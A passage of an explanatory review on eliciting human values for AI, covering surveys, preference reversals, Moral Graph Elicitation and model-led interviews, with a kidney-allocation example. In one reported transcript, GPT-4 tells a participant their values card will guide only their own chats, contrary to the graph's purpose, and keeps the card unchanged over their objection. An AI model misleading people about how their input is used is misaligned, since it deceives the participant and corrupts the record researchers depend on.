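# Eliciting Human Values for AI Systems: Direct Questions, Observed Choices and Deliberation

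## What it means to elicit values, and how to tell whether it worked

Value elicitation is any procedure for drawing out what people value. Survey researchers, economists and clinicians have long practised it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now need it too, because they can't build a system that respects people's values without first finding out what those values are. The three main methods are asking people what they value, observing what they choose, and having them think and argue the matter through. Whether combining these methods gives a fuller picture than any one of them, as is commonly believed, depends on what "fuller" means and on what an elicitation measures.

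### The kidney case and the basic terms

Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who could receive it. One is 34, has two small children and has waited eight months. The other is 61 and has waited four years. The hospital wants software to help its staff decide such cases, so it first needs to know what people think should count. They might choose the years of life each patient would gain, the time spent waiting, whether a patient has children, or none of these, in which case a lottery would do.

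A *value* is something a person treats as a reason for choosing or judging, such as fairness or care, beyond liking one option more. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another, for any reason. "Give it to the younger patient" expresses a preference, while "whoever has waited longest has the stronger claim" expresses a value. Usage varies a good deal between fields. *Clarifying Values*, a systematic review of methods that help patients decide about treatment, uses "values" for anything that matters to a person in a health decision, from feelings about a treatment to religious commitments. In *Values in Science*, Elliott and Korf argue that philosophers of science use several concepts of value without distinguishing them.

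A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses an AI system, is affected by it or is responsible for it. The kidney software's stakeholders include surgeons and nurses, the two patients and their families, everyone else on the waiting list, and the hospital's managers. They may well disagree along professional lines. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that nurses' training may stress holistic care and speaking up for the patient, while physicians' training may stress accurate diagnosis and treatment. Pooling the two groups' answers can hide this difference.

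An elicitation produces a record called a *value representation*, which can be a list, a set of weights, written criteria or a trained model. The hospital might record one respondent's values as weights of 0.5 on years of life gained, 0.3 on waiting time and 0.2 on dependants. It then aggregates many people's representations into one by averaging, voting or negotiation. Finally, engineers train a model on the result, or a committee writes rules from it. Value elicitation covers only drawing out the values and recording them. Mistakes made there carry through to the end, since no voting rule can restore a consideration that respondents had no chance to mention.

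### Why a preference is not yet a value

Two members of the public both give the kidney to the younger patient, so their recorded preferences are identical. One does so because a younger recipient would probably gain more years of life, the other because the patient has children. If the younger patient in the next case is a 34-year-old without children, only the second respondent has a reason to choose differently.

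Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, build a general case on this gap. Alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values, and they call its dominant approach "preferentist". A preferentist takes preferences as an adequate stand-in for values, treats rational behaviour as the satisfaction of preferences, and gives the AI system the job of satisfying them too. In practice engineers assume that each person has a utility function U, which assigns every outcome a single number, and they infer U from the person's choices. The usual model allows for error by making the probability of a choice c grow with its expected utility:

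P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β increases, the person picks the best option more and more reliably.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, which a list of preferences leaves out. Giving each outcome a single number also assumes that a person can compare any two outcomes. Someone who cannot say how to weigh four years of waiting against ten extra years of life may pick each patient half the time, and the model will record this indecision as a judgment that the two are equal. The formula also treats departures from the best choice as noise, but people depart from it systematically, for example because of framing effects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards that suit their social role, such as the standards for a good assistant, and have stakeholders negotiate those standards.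 Their paper is a broad critical review and does not try to argue decisively for any one thesis. Its objections still allow preferences to be used as evidence of values, but the hospital has to work out which values a choice between patients reflects.

Preferences and values are also only two of the things an AI system might follow. Gabriel (2020) distinguished six in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*.

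| Target | The system does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | Literal obedience, as when King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | The intention may itself be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them or settle for little because they have had little |
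| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | Good information and sound reasoning are compatible with harmful ends |
| Interests | what is objectively best for the person | Trade-offs between different people remain open |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone must choose which values, and whose |

The list has to go beyond interests because, in the kidney case, a kidney is in the interest of both patients. Gabriel favours the last target because he thinks moral principles can combine the others, for instance by letting people direct a system as they wish so long as it harms nobody. In practice the system would follow people's beliefs about value, and Gabriel sees the central task as finding principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)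 repeats the list and describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

Technical research has mostly not followed. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four much-cited papers on training language models and other agents with human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept the 94 that deal centrally with value alignment, and two annotators answered a fixed set of questions about each. Of these 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe values, yet 90% treat values as measurable, meaning that researchers can record them as data with negligible loss of precision. Preferences stand in for values in 82%, and 91% do not specify whose values they mean.

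According to the same review, 53% of the papers treat values as static. That figure deserves little weight, because the annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper took values to be static or dynamic. They agreed more often on measurability (89%) and on whether a paper defines values (75%). The review's four starting papers all belong to the tradition of learning from human feedback, so work that cites them was likely to rely on preferences. The review therefore describes that tradition well but is less informative about alignment research outside it.

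### Three kinds of evidence

The three methods use different evidence of people's values. With *direct questioning*, the evidence is what people say when asked to state, rate, rank or explain their values. The hospital might ask an *abstract question*, which is about a value in general and includes no situation or trade-off, such as "How important is fairness in medicine?" It might also ask people to explain why waiting time should count.

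*Observed behaviour* is what people do when the consequences are real. For the kidney software, this could mean the hospital's records of which patients its surgeons chose. But those records cover only the people who had the power to choose and only the cases that came up.

The remaining kind of evidence is a judgment that someone forms after working through reasons. In *reflection*, one person reconsiders a judgment in light of reasons. In *deliberation*, a group exchanges information and reasons before its members judge. Both usually end in a statement or a vote, which can look just like a survey answer on paper but differs in how the person arrived at it.

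*Scenario choices* fall between stated values and real-life choices. The researcher describes a case, usually hypothetical, and the respondent chooses between options. If there are exactly two options, the task is a *pairwise comparison*. The respondent must give something up and need not name a reason, as in real life, but the choice has no real consequences, as in a survey. For example, clicking on one of two patient profiles doesn't affect who gets a kidney.

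### Whether the asking finds values or makes them

All of these methods seem to presuppose that there is something in a person's head to find. Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist, observed in *Value Elicitation* that survey research, attitude research, economics and decision research differ considerably in what they assume about it. One view is that values exist before anybody asks, and a good method measures them, perhaps with some error. The other is that people partly construct their answers while being asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* opens with Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's analogy of three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted the third umpire best.

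The argument for that conclusion goes back to an essay by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, *Knowing What You Want* (1988), which first appeared in 1980. The essay challenges the common assumption among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable things are, which careful questions bring out without changing them. People sometimes do not know what they want, or have difficulty working it out, but may answer anyway. The way they are questioned then strongly shapes their answers. It can confuse them, which produces random error, or hint at a "correct" response, which produces systematic error. It can also suggest that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are, which makes the answers too extreme. Anyone who acts on such answers may act against the interests of the people who gave them.

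This argument can be put to the test. If a settled preference exists, two sound ways of asking about it should give the same ranking, just as two thermometers should agree on which of two patients has the higher fever. Economists and psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it with gambles, in one study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. A typical pair consisted of a safe bet and a long shot:

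- The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets had an average gain of nine chips. Participants first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often. Yet they put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time, and even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% did so. Careless answers would have produced inconsistencies in both directions, but these were mostly in one direction, since the figures imply that only about one in nine of those who chose the long shot did not price it higher.

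A person with such a *preference reversal* can lose money without playing either gamble. They will buy the long shot at the higher price they put on it, swap it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and sell the safe bet back for less. Some participants did this repeatedly.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding. They drew up thirteen possible objections, raised the incentives, allowed participants to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted. Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman identified the cause. In a reversal, a person prefers the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot. Either the person's preferences are circular, or a stated price does not match what the person would choose when offered that sum or the bet. Only 10% of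 the reversals were circular. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. One explanation is that asking people for a price makes them focus on the money in the gamble. When the researchers replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Another experiment that Slovic describes is closer to the kidney case than the one with gambling chips. Respondents chose between two road safety programmes, and 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People gave the more important feature, the number of lives saved, far more weight when they chose than when they filled in the missing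 figure. If the same holds for transplants, a hospital that asks people to choose between patients will get different weights from one that asks how many extra years of life would make up for four years of waiting.

One reply is that values people care about and have lived with may be much better formed than their preferences between these bets. The bets in each pair were close in worth, so a small push could tip people from one to the other, and few people hold settled views about gambles with odds in twelfths. Two later teams made reversals disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But it is hard to say whether the penalties uncovered a preference or trained people into one, and members of the public who are asked about kidneys get no such training.

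Evidence from health care gives the reply some support. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2006) asked fifteen people to value 41 states of ill health by the standard gamble, in which a person states what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. Each person answered alone, the group discussed the answers, and everyone could then revise their own. Seven people did, but they changed only 16 of 441 valuations (3.6%), and the group averages barely moved. The group was small, well educated and trained in the task, and people may have been reluctant to change a number they had just written down. Stein and colleagues also describe a study by Alan Shiell and others that tested 42 people again after seven weeks. Most gave stable answers, but a third changed theirs and said the interview had made them think more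 deeply about their values. In a further study with 92 people, answers varied less as participants repeated the task. The participants may have come to know their own view by taking part, in which case the questioning partly produced their stable answers.

Even values that people describe as beyond trade-offs can weaken a little. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied people who held, for example, that no economic gain could justify felling old-growth forest. Having to think of counterexamples had some effect on their stance. People also do not always choose the same patient when asked twice about the same pair of kidney patients.

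The most plausible position lies between the two accounts. People largely have general reasons already, but largely construct the precise weights they give them. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, and that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2006) divides any evaluation into four parts. Someone specifies the question, and the respondent understands its terms, works out a value for it from more general values, and expresses that value in public form. A respondent may be quite sure that both fairness and saving life matter, and still have to invent an exchange rate between them when a hospital asks for one. This also changes the job of the person asking. In a passage that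 Slovic quotes, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic compare designers of valuation surveys to architects who build a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists who uncover one.

### Four tests of a fuller representation

If some of the values an elicitation records did not exist beforehand, the hospital cannot judge the record by comparing it with what people valued before. It can instead apply four less ambitious tests.

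*Coverage* is how many of a person's values on a matter appear in the representation. Nobody has a complete list of those values, so researchers can only compare methods and see which values each one missed.

*Prediction* is how well the representation forecasts the person's later judgments, and the result depends on how the researcher collects them. Given preference reversals, a model built from choices may predict further choices well but stated prices badly. The elicitation method influences which values come to light, so a fair test has to use later judgments that do not favour one method.

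*Stability* is how often a person gives the same answer to the same question at another time. *Endorsement* is whether people accept the representation as theirs when it is shown to them. It is the only test that leaves the final judgment to the respondent, but people may accept a representation that flatters them. On the constructive account, showing it to them is also another elicitation that can shape what they think.

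A representation can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the hospital interviews a respondent, Ana, at length and identifies six considerations, including urgency and the wish not to punish people for past drinking. The list has good coverage but no weights, so it cannot predict which patient Ana would choose when two considerations conflict. The hospital then fits a model to forty of her pairwise comparisons, and the model predicts nine out of ten of her next choices, mainly from the patients' ages. When Ana sees this, she does not endorse the model, because she meant to favour those who would gain the most years of life and regards a preference for youth as such as discrimination.

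Simpler records can do well on the remaining tests for poor reasons. If the hospital asks Ana each month only whether waiting time should count, and she always says yes, the record is perfectly stable but covers only one value. She will also readily endorse "every patient deserves equal concern", but that is consistent with choosing either patient, so it doesn't help predict which one she would choose.

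Stability is the hardest of the four to interpret. Suppose Ana joins a discussion in which a nurse explains that some patients get on the list late because their doctors were slow to refer them. Ana now gives waiting time less weight. Her answers have become less stable, but she may endorse the new one more firmly than the old. To tell this kind of change from wavering, the hospital needs to know why she changed her mind and whether the new answer lasts.

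## Direct questioning: what people can say about their values

The simplest way to find out why Ana changed her mind is to ask her. Forms of direct questioning differ mainly in how much they leave to the respondent. On a rating scale, Ana only rates considerations the hospital has already named. In an interview, she can raise her own, and her answers influence what the interviewer asks next.

| Format | Sample question | What it records |
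|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | "How important is it that a patient has waited a long time, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (extremely)?" | A number for each listed consideration |
| Ranking | "Put these in order of importance: years of life gained, waiting time, dependants." | An order |
| Point allocation | "Divide 100 points among years of life gained, waiting time and dependants." | A set of weights |
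| Open question | "What should decide who gets a donor kidney, and why?" | The respondent's own words |
| Guided interview | "Tell me about a time you had to share out something scarce. What did you pay attention to?" | A transcript |
| Interview by a language model | "You said that parents should come first. Does that still hold if the children are grown up?" | A transcript, and often the model's summary of it |

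### From rating scales to interviews

The Portrait Values Questionnaire, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, is one of the best-established rating scales for values. Its revised version contains 57 short portraits of people, three for each of 19 values, and respondents rate how much each person resembles them on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) explain in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that the raw ratings need correcting because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. Suppose Ana rates years of life, waiting time and dependants at 6, 5 and 4, and Ben rates them at 4, 3 and 2. Subtracting each person's average gives both of them +1, 0 and −1. These corrected scores don't show whether Ben cares less about all three or just avoids high numbers. They also add up to zero, so if the score for one consideration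 rises, at least one other must fall.

Ranking stops people from calling everything important, but it doesn't show how much more important one item is than another. Point allocation does, at least roughly. If Ana gives 50 points to years of life and 30 to waiting time, the hospital has weights it can use, although it still doesn't know how many extra years would outweigh four years of waiting. Neither format lets people express a prohibition. A respondent who thinks a patient's income must never count will give it zero points, and so will one who merely finds it unimportant.

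All three formats miss any consideration that the hospital left off its list. An open question can pick up missing considerations, along with people's reasons, but only if they come to mind at that moment. If Ben doesn't mention dependants, he may have rejected them as a reason or not thought of them. People also write down rules that they don't follow when they judge a specific case. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked participants to describe which email addresses a website should accept. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

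An interviewer can ask about such gaps. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) describes good practice as asking one question at a time, probing for detail, and not judging or leading the respondent. Interviewers usually start with concrete experiences and work towards general reflections. Interviews take time, so samples tend to be small. Somebody also has to turn each transcript into a value representation, which can introduce error. When two people in the same study independently scored how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, they gave the same score 53% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time.

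### Generative active task elicitation

Language models make interviews much cheaper. Li and colleagues called their approach *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). A language model questions a person, and a model then uses the transcript to predict the person's judgments about new cases. The record, s, should take little effort to produce and lead to accurate predictions. In simplified form, the aim is to make this sum as small as possible on average:

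α · C(s) + β · D(f, f̂(s))

Here C is the time and effort the person spends, f is the person's actual judgments, f̂(s) is the model's predictions of those judgments from the record, and D is the disagreement between the two. The constants α and β set how much each part matters.

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people to test ways of eliciting views on three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, which email addresses to accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants used older methods, such as writing a paragraph of instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed the others for five minutes, using invented cases for them to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open-ended questions. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

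One participant thought it was right to steal bread for a starving child, but wrong for someone who could afford bread to steal it when the shop was closed, "bc you are causing damage to the store". A yes-or-no answer would have left out that reason.

The interviews improved predictions in all three domains compared with GPT-4's guesses before any interaction, although for email addresses the improvement was significant only with the invented cases. In six of ten comparisons, interviews led to better predictions than instructions people wrote themselves. Yes-or-no questions had the most consistent advantage. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. But on the bread question, the closest of the three to the kidney case, the sample was too small to establish that interviewing was better. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants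 with GPT-4 playing invented people, which worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgments.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

A transcript can help predict judgments without stating anyone's values clearly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed a method called Moral Graph Elicitation to record values explicitly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and intimate. Only intimacy reflects a value, because it is part of what the person cares about in the friendship. To make values concrete, they ask people what they pay attention to when they choose.

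The method has five steps:

1. **The contested prompt.** The participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask ChatGPT. The trial offered three, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.
2. **The chat.** GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to in similar choices. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good the rule protects. It can also ask for a story from the participant's life, or about someone they admire.
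3. **The values card.** GPT-4 writes a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, includes moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. If an existing card seems to express the same value, the participant sees that one instead. They can ask for changes.
4. **The judgment of wisdom.** GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, such as a parent who gives up instilling discipline in favour of igniting curiosity. Each participant reads three stories and judges whether the person became wiser. A value is wiser in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one there. It may clarify what was important about the old value, or balance it against something else that matters.
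5. **The graph.** The cards become points in a network. An arrow runs from one card to another if most participants who judged the pair thought the second was wiser in that context. PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages by their links, then ranks the cards. A card gains more from an arrow if the card it comes from also ranks highly.

In the kidney case, Ana's card might list "extra years the patient would gain" and "signs that a judgment about benefit has become a judgment about age". The card would then record the distinction between benefit and age, which the model of her forty choices did not capture.

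Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes. Nearly all (97%) reached a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. The finished graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. Limited evidence, from one card in one scenario, suggests that the method can identify expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among people who said they had had or considered an abortion. Its PageRank position rose as more participants' judgments came in, while its position by direct votes fell slightly.

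The trial covered only three prompts and one country. The 97% shows that people could finish the process, and the 89.1% measures endorsement. Neither shows whether a card predicts its owner's later judgments or whether the same person would produce a similar card a month later. Klingefjord and colleagues did test whether cards carry over to other situations, and found that participants chose cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). They took this as a sign that the values generalise, but cards general enough to suit almost any question would produce the same result.

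The greater difficulty is that a language model writes the card. In one transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues published, a participant answered the abortion question by saying that life is sacred and abortion is murder. GPT-4 asked about the participant's own life, then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted this only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with this participant, even though the graph was designed to guide a model that serves many people. The participant refused again, then agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked them for submitting the value and left the card unchanged, and by the trial's measure this participant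 had reached a card.

People may not notice when a model misjudges their values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a model predict 20 people's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire from about a month of their conversations with a chatbot. The predictions matched people's answers moderately well, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

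The stories in the fourth step carry a similar risk, because GPT-4 is instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants who say yes may be responding to how well the story is told, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how easily a well-told story could sway participants.

### Model-led interviews in 2025 and 2026

Later work has used model-led interviews on a much larger scale. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, tested a tool called Anthropic Interviewer on 1,250 professionals. Claude drafts an interview plan, which researchers revise. It then talks to each participant for 10 to 15 minutes and helps to analyse the transcripts. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the tool interviewed 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries in 70 languages. Many began by talking about productivity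 but gave other priorities when asked what greater productivity would enable. For example, a wish to automate emails turned out to be a wish for more time with family. A rating scale for productivity would have missed this. However, everyone in the sample already used Claude, and Claude assigned each person's hopes to a single main category.

Scale is useful only if the interviews are good enough. Guven and colleagues made the first direct comparison by randomly assigning 41 university students to a text chat with either a small language model or a human interviewer who was trained but not an expert. The model asked an average of 31 questions and the humans 14, partly because the model took three seconds to write a question and the humans took 39. Students interviewed by the model wrote 65% more text. Their answers were about as specific, scoring 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for the human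 interviews, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the model skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by a human did. Because the human interviewers had to type, they also couldn't use tone of voice and had much less chance to build trust.

Researchers are also training models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that starts with broad questions and moves on to detailed ones. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) shows why such training is needed. Models often got near-perfect scores at writing personalised summaries when users volunteered their preferences, but did far worse when they had to ask. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains a model to help people who don't yet know what they want. In a study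 with 75 people doing writing tasks, 84% rated their satisfaction with it at 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the model without this training. Some felt that it had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming. A model that offers options also helps to construct people's values, if people partly construct them while answering.

Rahman and colleagues found direct evidence of such influence. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner preferred to stay. Some participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any value. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Those who chatted then gave more weight to personal goals, relative to social ones, than those who read the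 list. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point questionnaire and nearly vanished by the next task.

Li and colleagues found no such shift when they compared the judgments of people who talked to GPT-4 and people who only wrote instructions. But the studies measured different things, and a model that suggests considerations may influence people more than one that mainly asks questions. The hospital could check for a shift by repeating its most important questions a few days after the interview.

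Other researchers recommend model-led interviews only for some purposes. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, considers them useful for sensitive topics, where people may give a human interviewer the respectable answer, and when complex follow-up questions are unnecessary. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) limits them to short, focused, low-risk work with human oversight. Whether a patient's past drinking should count is a sensitive question, but it may need careful follow-up, and the stakes are high. The hospital could use a model to survey many members of the public and have experienced interviewers talk to patients and transplant staff.

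### What asking can reach, and whether people know

One objection to every format of direct questioning is that people may be unable to report the mental processes behind their choices, in which case their explanations may be plausible stories that they make up afterwards. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* traces this objection to "Telling more than we can know", a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. The objection affects some uses of direct questioning much more than others.

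The evidence against trusting self-reports is strongest when people explain their views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. 69% failed to notice at least one reversal, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before. Fluent reasons are therefore poor evidence that someone holds a view firmly.

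But people can often tell which features influenced them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which participants chose between options with several features and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the process they inferred from the choices using a computational model. Accuracy varied widely, but many people were highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Choosing between kidney patients also means weighing several features, although moral choices may be harder to report on honestly than everyday ones. The hospital can test Ana's explanation. If she cares about years of life gained and not about youth, she should choose an older patient over a younger one when the older patient would gain more years.

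Asking can also reveal limits that people will not trade away. Ben's choices can show that he never favours the richer patient, but not whether he would do so for a large enough benefit. He can say that he wouldn't. This is a claim about what he accepts as a reason, so it doesn't require him to know what caused his past choices. He may still be wrong about how firm the limit is, since Baron and Leshner found that counterexamples could weaken such commitments somewhat.

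People also break limits they sincerely hold. All 125 creative professionals Anthropic interviewed wanted to stay in control of their work, yet many described times when AI had made the creative decisions. "I hate to admit it, but the plugin has most of the control," one musician said. A log of the musician's work would show the loss of control but not the regret, which is evidence that the limit still matters to them.

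There is no behaviour to observe in situations that nobody has faced. The hospital's records can't show whether its software should be allowed to overrule a surgeon, because it has never had such software. Records of human decisions also can't settle what an AI system should do in the same role. Klingefjord and colleagues note that the right values for an AI system in therapy may differ from those for a human therapist. Nisbett and Wilson's problem does not arise here, because there is no past choice to explain, but people may predict their own reactions badly, like the participant who changed their mind about email addresses. Inventing specific cases during the interview, as GATE does, lets people discover some of these mistakes before anyone acts on their answers.

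People can also say that they want to be different from how they are. About a fifth of the hopes in Anthropic's large study were about becoming someone better through learning, healing or personal growth. A surgeon might admit to favouring patients who remind her of herself and want the software not to do the same. Software trained on her past choices would copy the bias. She can have this wish even if she doesn't understand why she favours those patients, though she may overstate it to make a good impression. In Klingefjord and colleagues' transcript, the participant recalled thinking they were pregnant in college and said they would have had an abortion then, but had since changed their mind about abortion as their faith matured. A record of what they would have done in college would have misrepresented what they valued by the time of the interview.

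## Why abstract questions fall short

Suppose the hospital asks Ana and Ben how important fairness is in deciding who gets a kidney, and both answer 6 out of 6. Ana means that nobody should lose out because of their age or past drinking, while Ben means that whoever has waited longest should come first. The hospital can't tell from their matching answers what its software should do when the 34-year-old and the 61-year-old need the same organ.

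Abstract questions can mislead in four ways. People can rate every value highly because they never have to give one up. They can use the same word for different things. They may hold a value without having thought about why, and change their answer once they do. They may also apply general principles more strictly to remote situations than to close ones, although the evidence for this has weakened considerably.

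### Nothing to give up

Ben can rate medical benefit 6 out of 6 as well, because rating one value highly doesn't require him to rate the other lower. The hospital needs to know what he would choose if the patient who has waited longest would gain the fewest years of life.

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, put general and specific questions to the same people. They recruited 743 Americans who matched the census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay, such as labelling data for AI systems) and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, 516, 607 and 140 remained. Everyone did three tasks:

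1. **General selection.** Respondents chose the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12, with a definition of each.
2. **Rating in a setting.** They rated how important seven of the values were for particular systems. One system predicted disease for a clinic and another predicted loan repayment for a bank. The other two chose advertisements for a marketing company and recommended films for a streaming service.
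3. **Conflict.** They said which of two values developers should put first in such a system. One question explained that treating everyone equally might make predictions less accurate, and asked whether fairness or performance should come first.

In the general task, 76% of the census-matched group chose safety, more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability, and fewer chose fairness. When performance and fairness conflicted, the same group split almost evenly, so their general answers were a poor guide to how they would choose between the two. Respondents across all three groups also favored different values in different settings, choosing performance for the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness for the bank and the marketing company.

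The ratings in the second task also differed little from one value to another. Respondents generally called the values very or extremely important, with the highest ratings for the clinic and the lowest for the streaming service. For six of the seven values, where a system was used mattered more than which value people were rating. In a statistical model of the ratings, the baselines for these six lay between 0.77 and 0.83, while the rating of fairness was 0.18 lower for the streaming service than for the bank.

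General questions can also hide disagreement between groups. Liberal-leaning respondents were 10% more likely than conservatives to put fairness among their top five values, but 15.5% more likely to choose it over performance. The practitioners, who leaned liberal twice as often as the public sample, chose fairness more often in the general task. They also rated most values less important than the public did. The crowdworkers' priorities were close to the public's.

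Even the conflict questions did not specify how much fairness might reduce accuracy. A respondent who would accept one extra misdiagnosis in a thousand for the sake of equal treatment might refuse fifty.

### One word, several meanings

Asking respondents to trade off values doesn't help much if they disagree about what those values mean. Jakesch and colleagues told everyone that a fair AI system treats all people equally, but did not study how different groups understood the values. In the kidney case, a respondent who accepts this definition could have in mind a lottery, a queue or a ranking by years of life gained, since each applies one rule to all patients.

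Open questions expose the problem because people answer in their own words. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a dataset of survey responses and chatbot conversations. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, though few came from the Global South. Each wrote two to five sentences about how an AI language model should behave whatever its task. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by a mixture of helpfulness and friendliness, at 23%.

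Most people who asked for truthfulness just wanted the model to be "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more had different ideas of truth. Some wanted the model to present every side so that users could decide for themselves, while others wanted it to rely on expert consensus. A smaller group trusted processes such as peer review. Others wanted the model to include unpopular claims, and one told it to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge".

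These demands can require different answers to the same question. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the model's factually correct replies as propaganda. A model that follows expert consensus would satisfy one person who asked for truthfulness and anger another. It is accurate to report that 49% want a truthful model, but developers who treat that figure as agreement will pick one meaning of "truthful" without noticing.

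People also attached conditions that a single rating would not capture. One wrote that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% opposed it, and the rest were unsure or had mixed views. Averaging their answers would give mild approval, a view few of them expressed.

Ambiguity also affected the analysis. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had interpreted some categories, including helpfulness, differently. The percentages for those categories are therefore rough, but the variety in what people wrote about truth doesn't depend on them.

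### Values without ready reasons

Asking people to explain themselves may not solve this, because they may not have an explanation ready. Most people have often heard that equality matters but have rarely had to defend that belief. Maio and Olson (1998) proposed in *Values as truisms* that values are often cultural truisms, meaning beliefs that are widely shared and rarely questioned.

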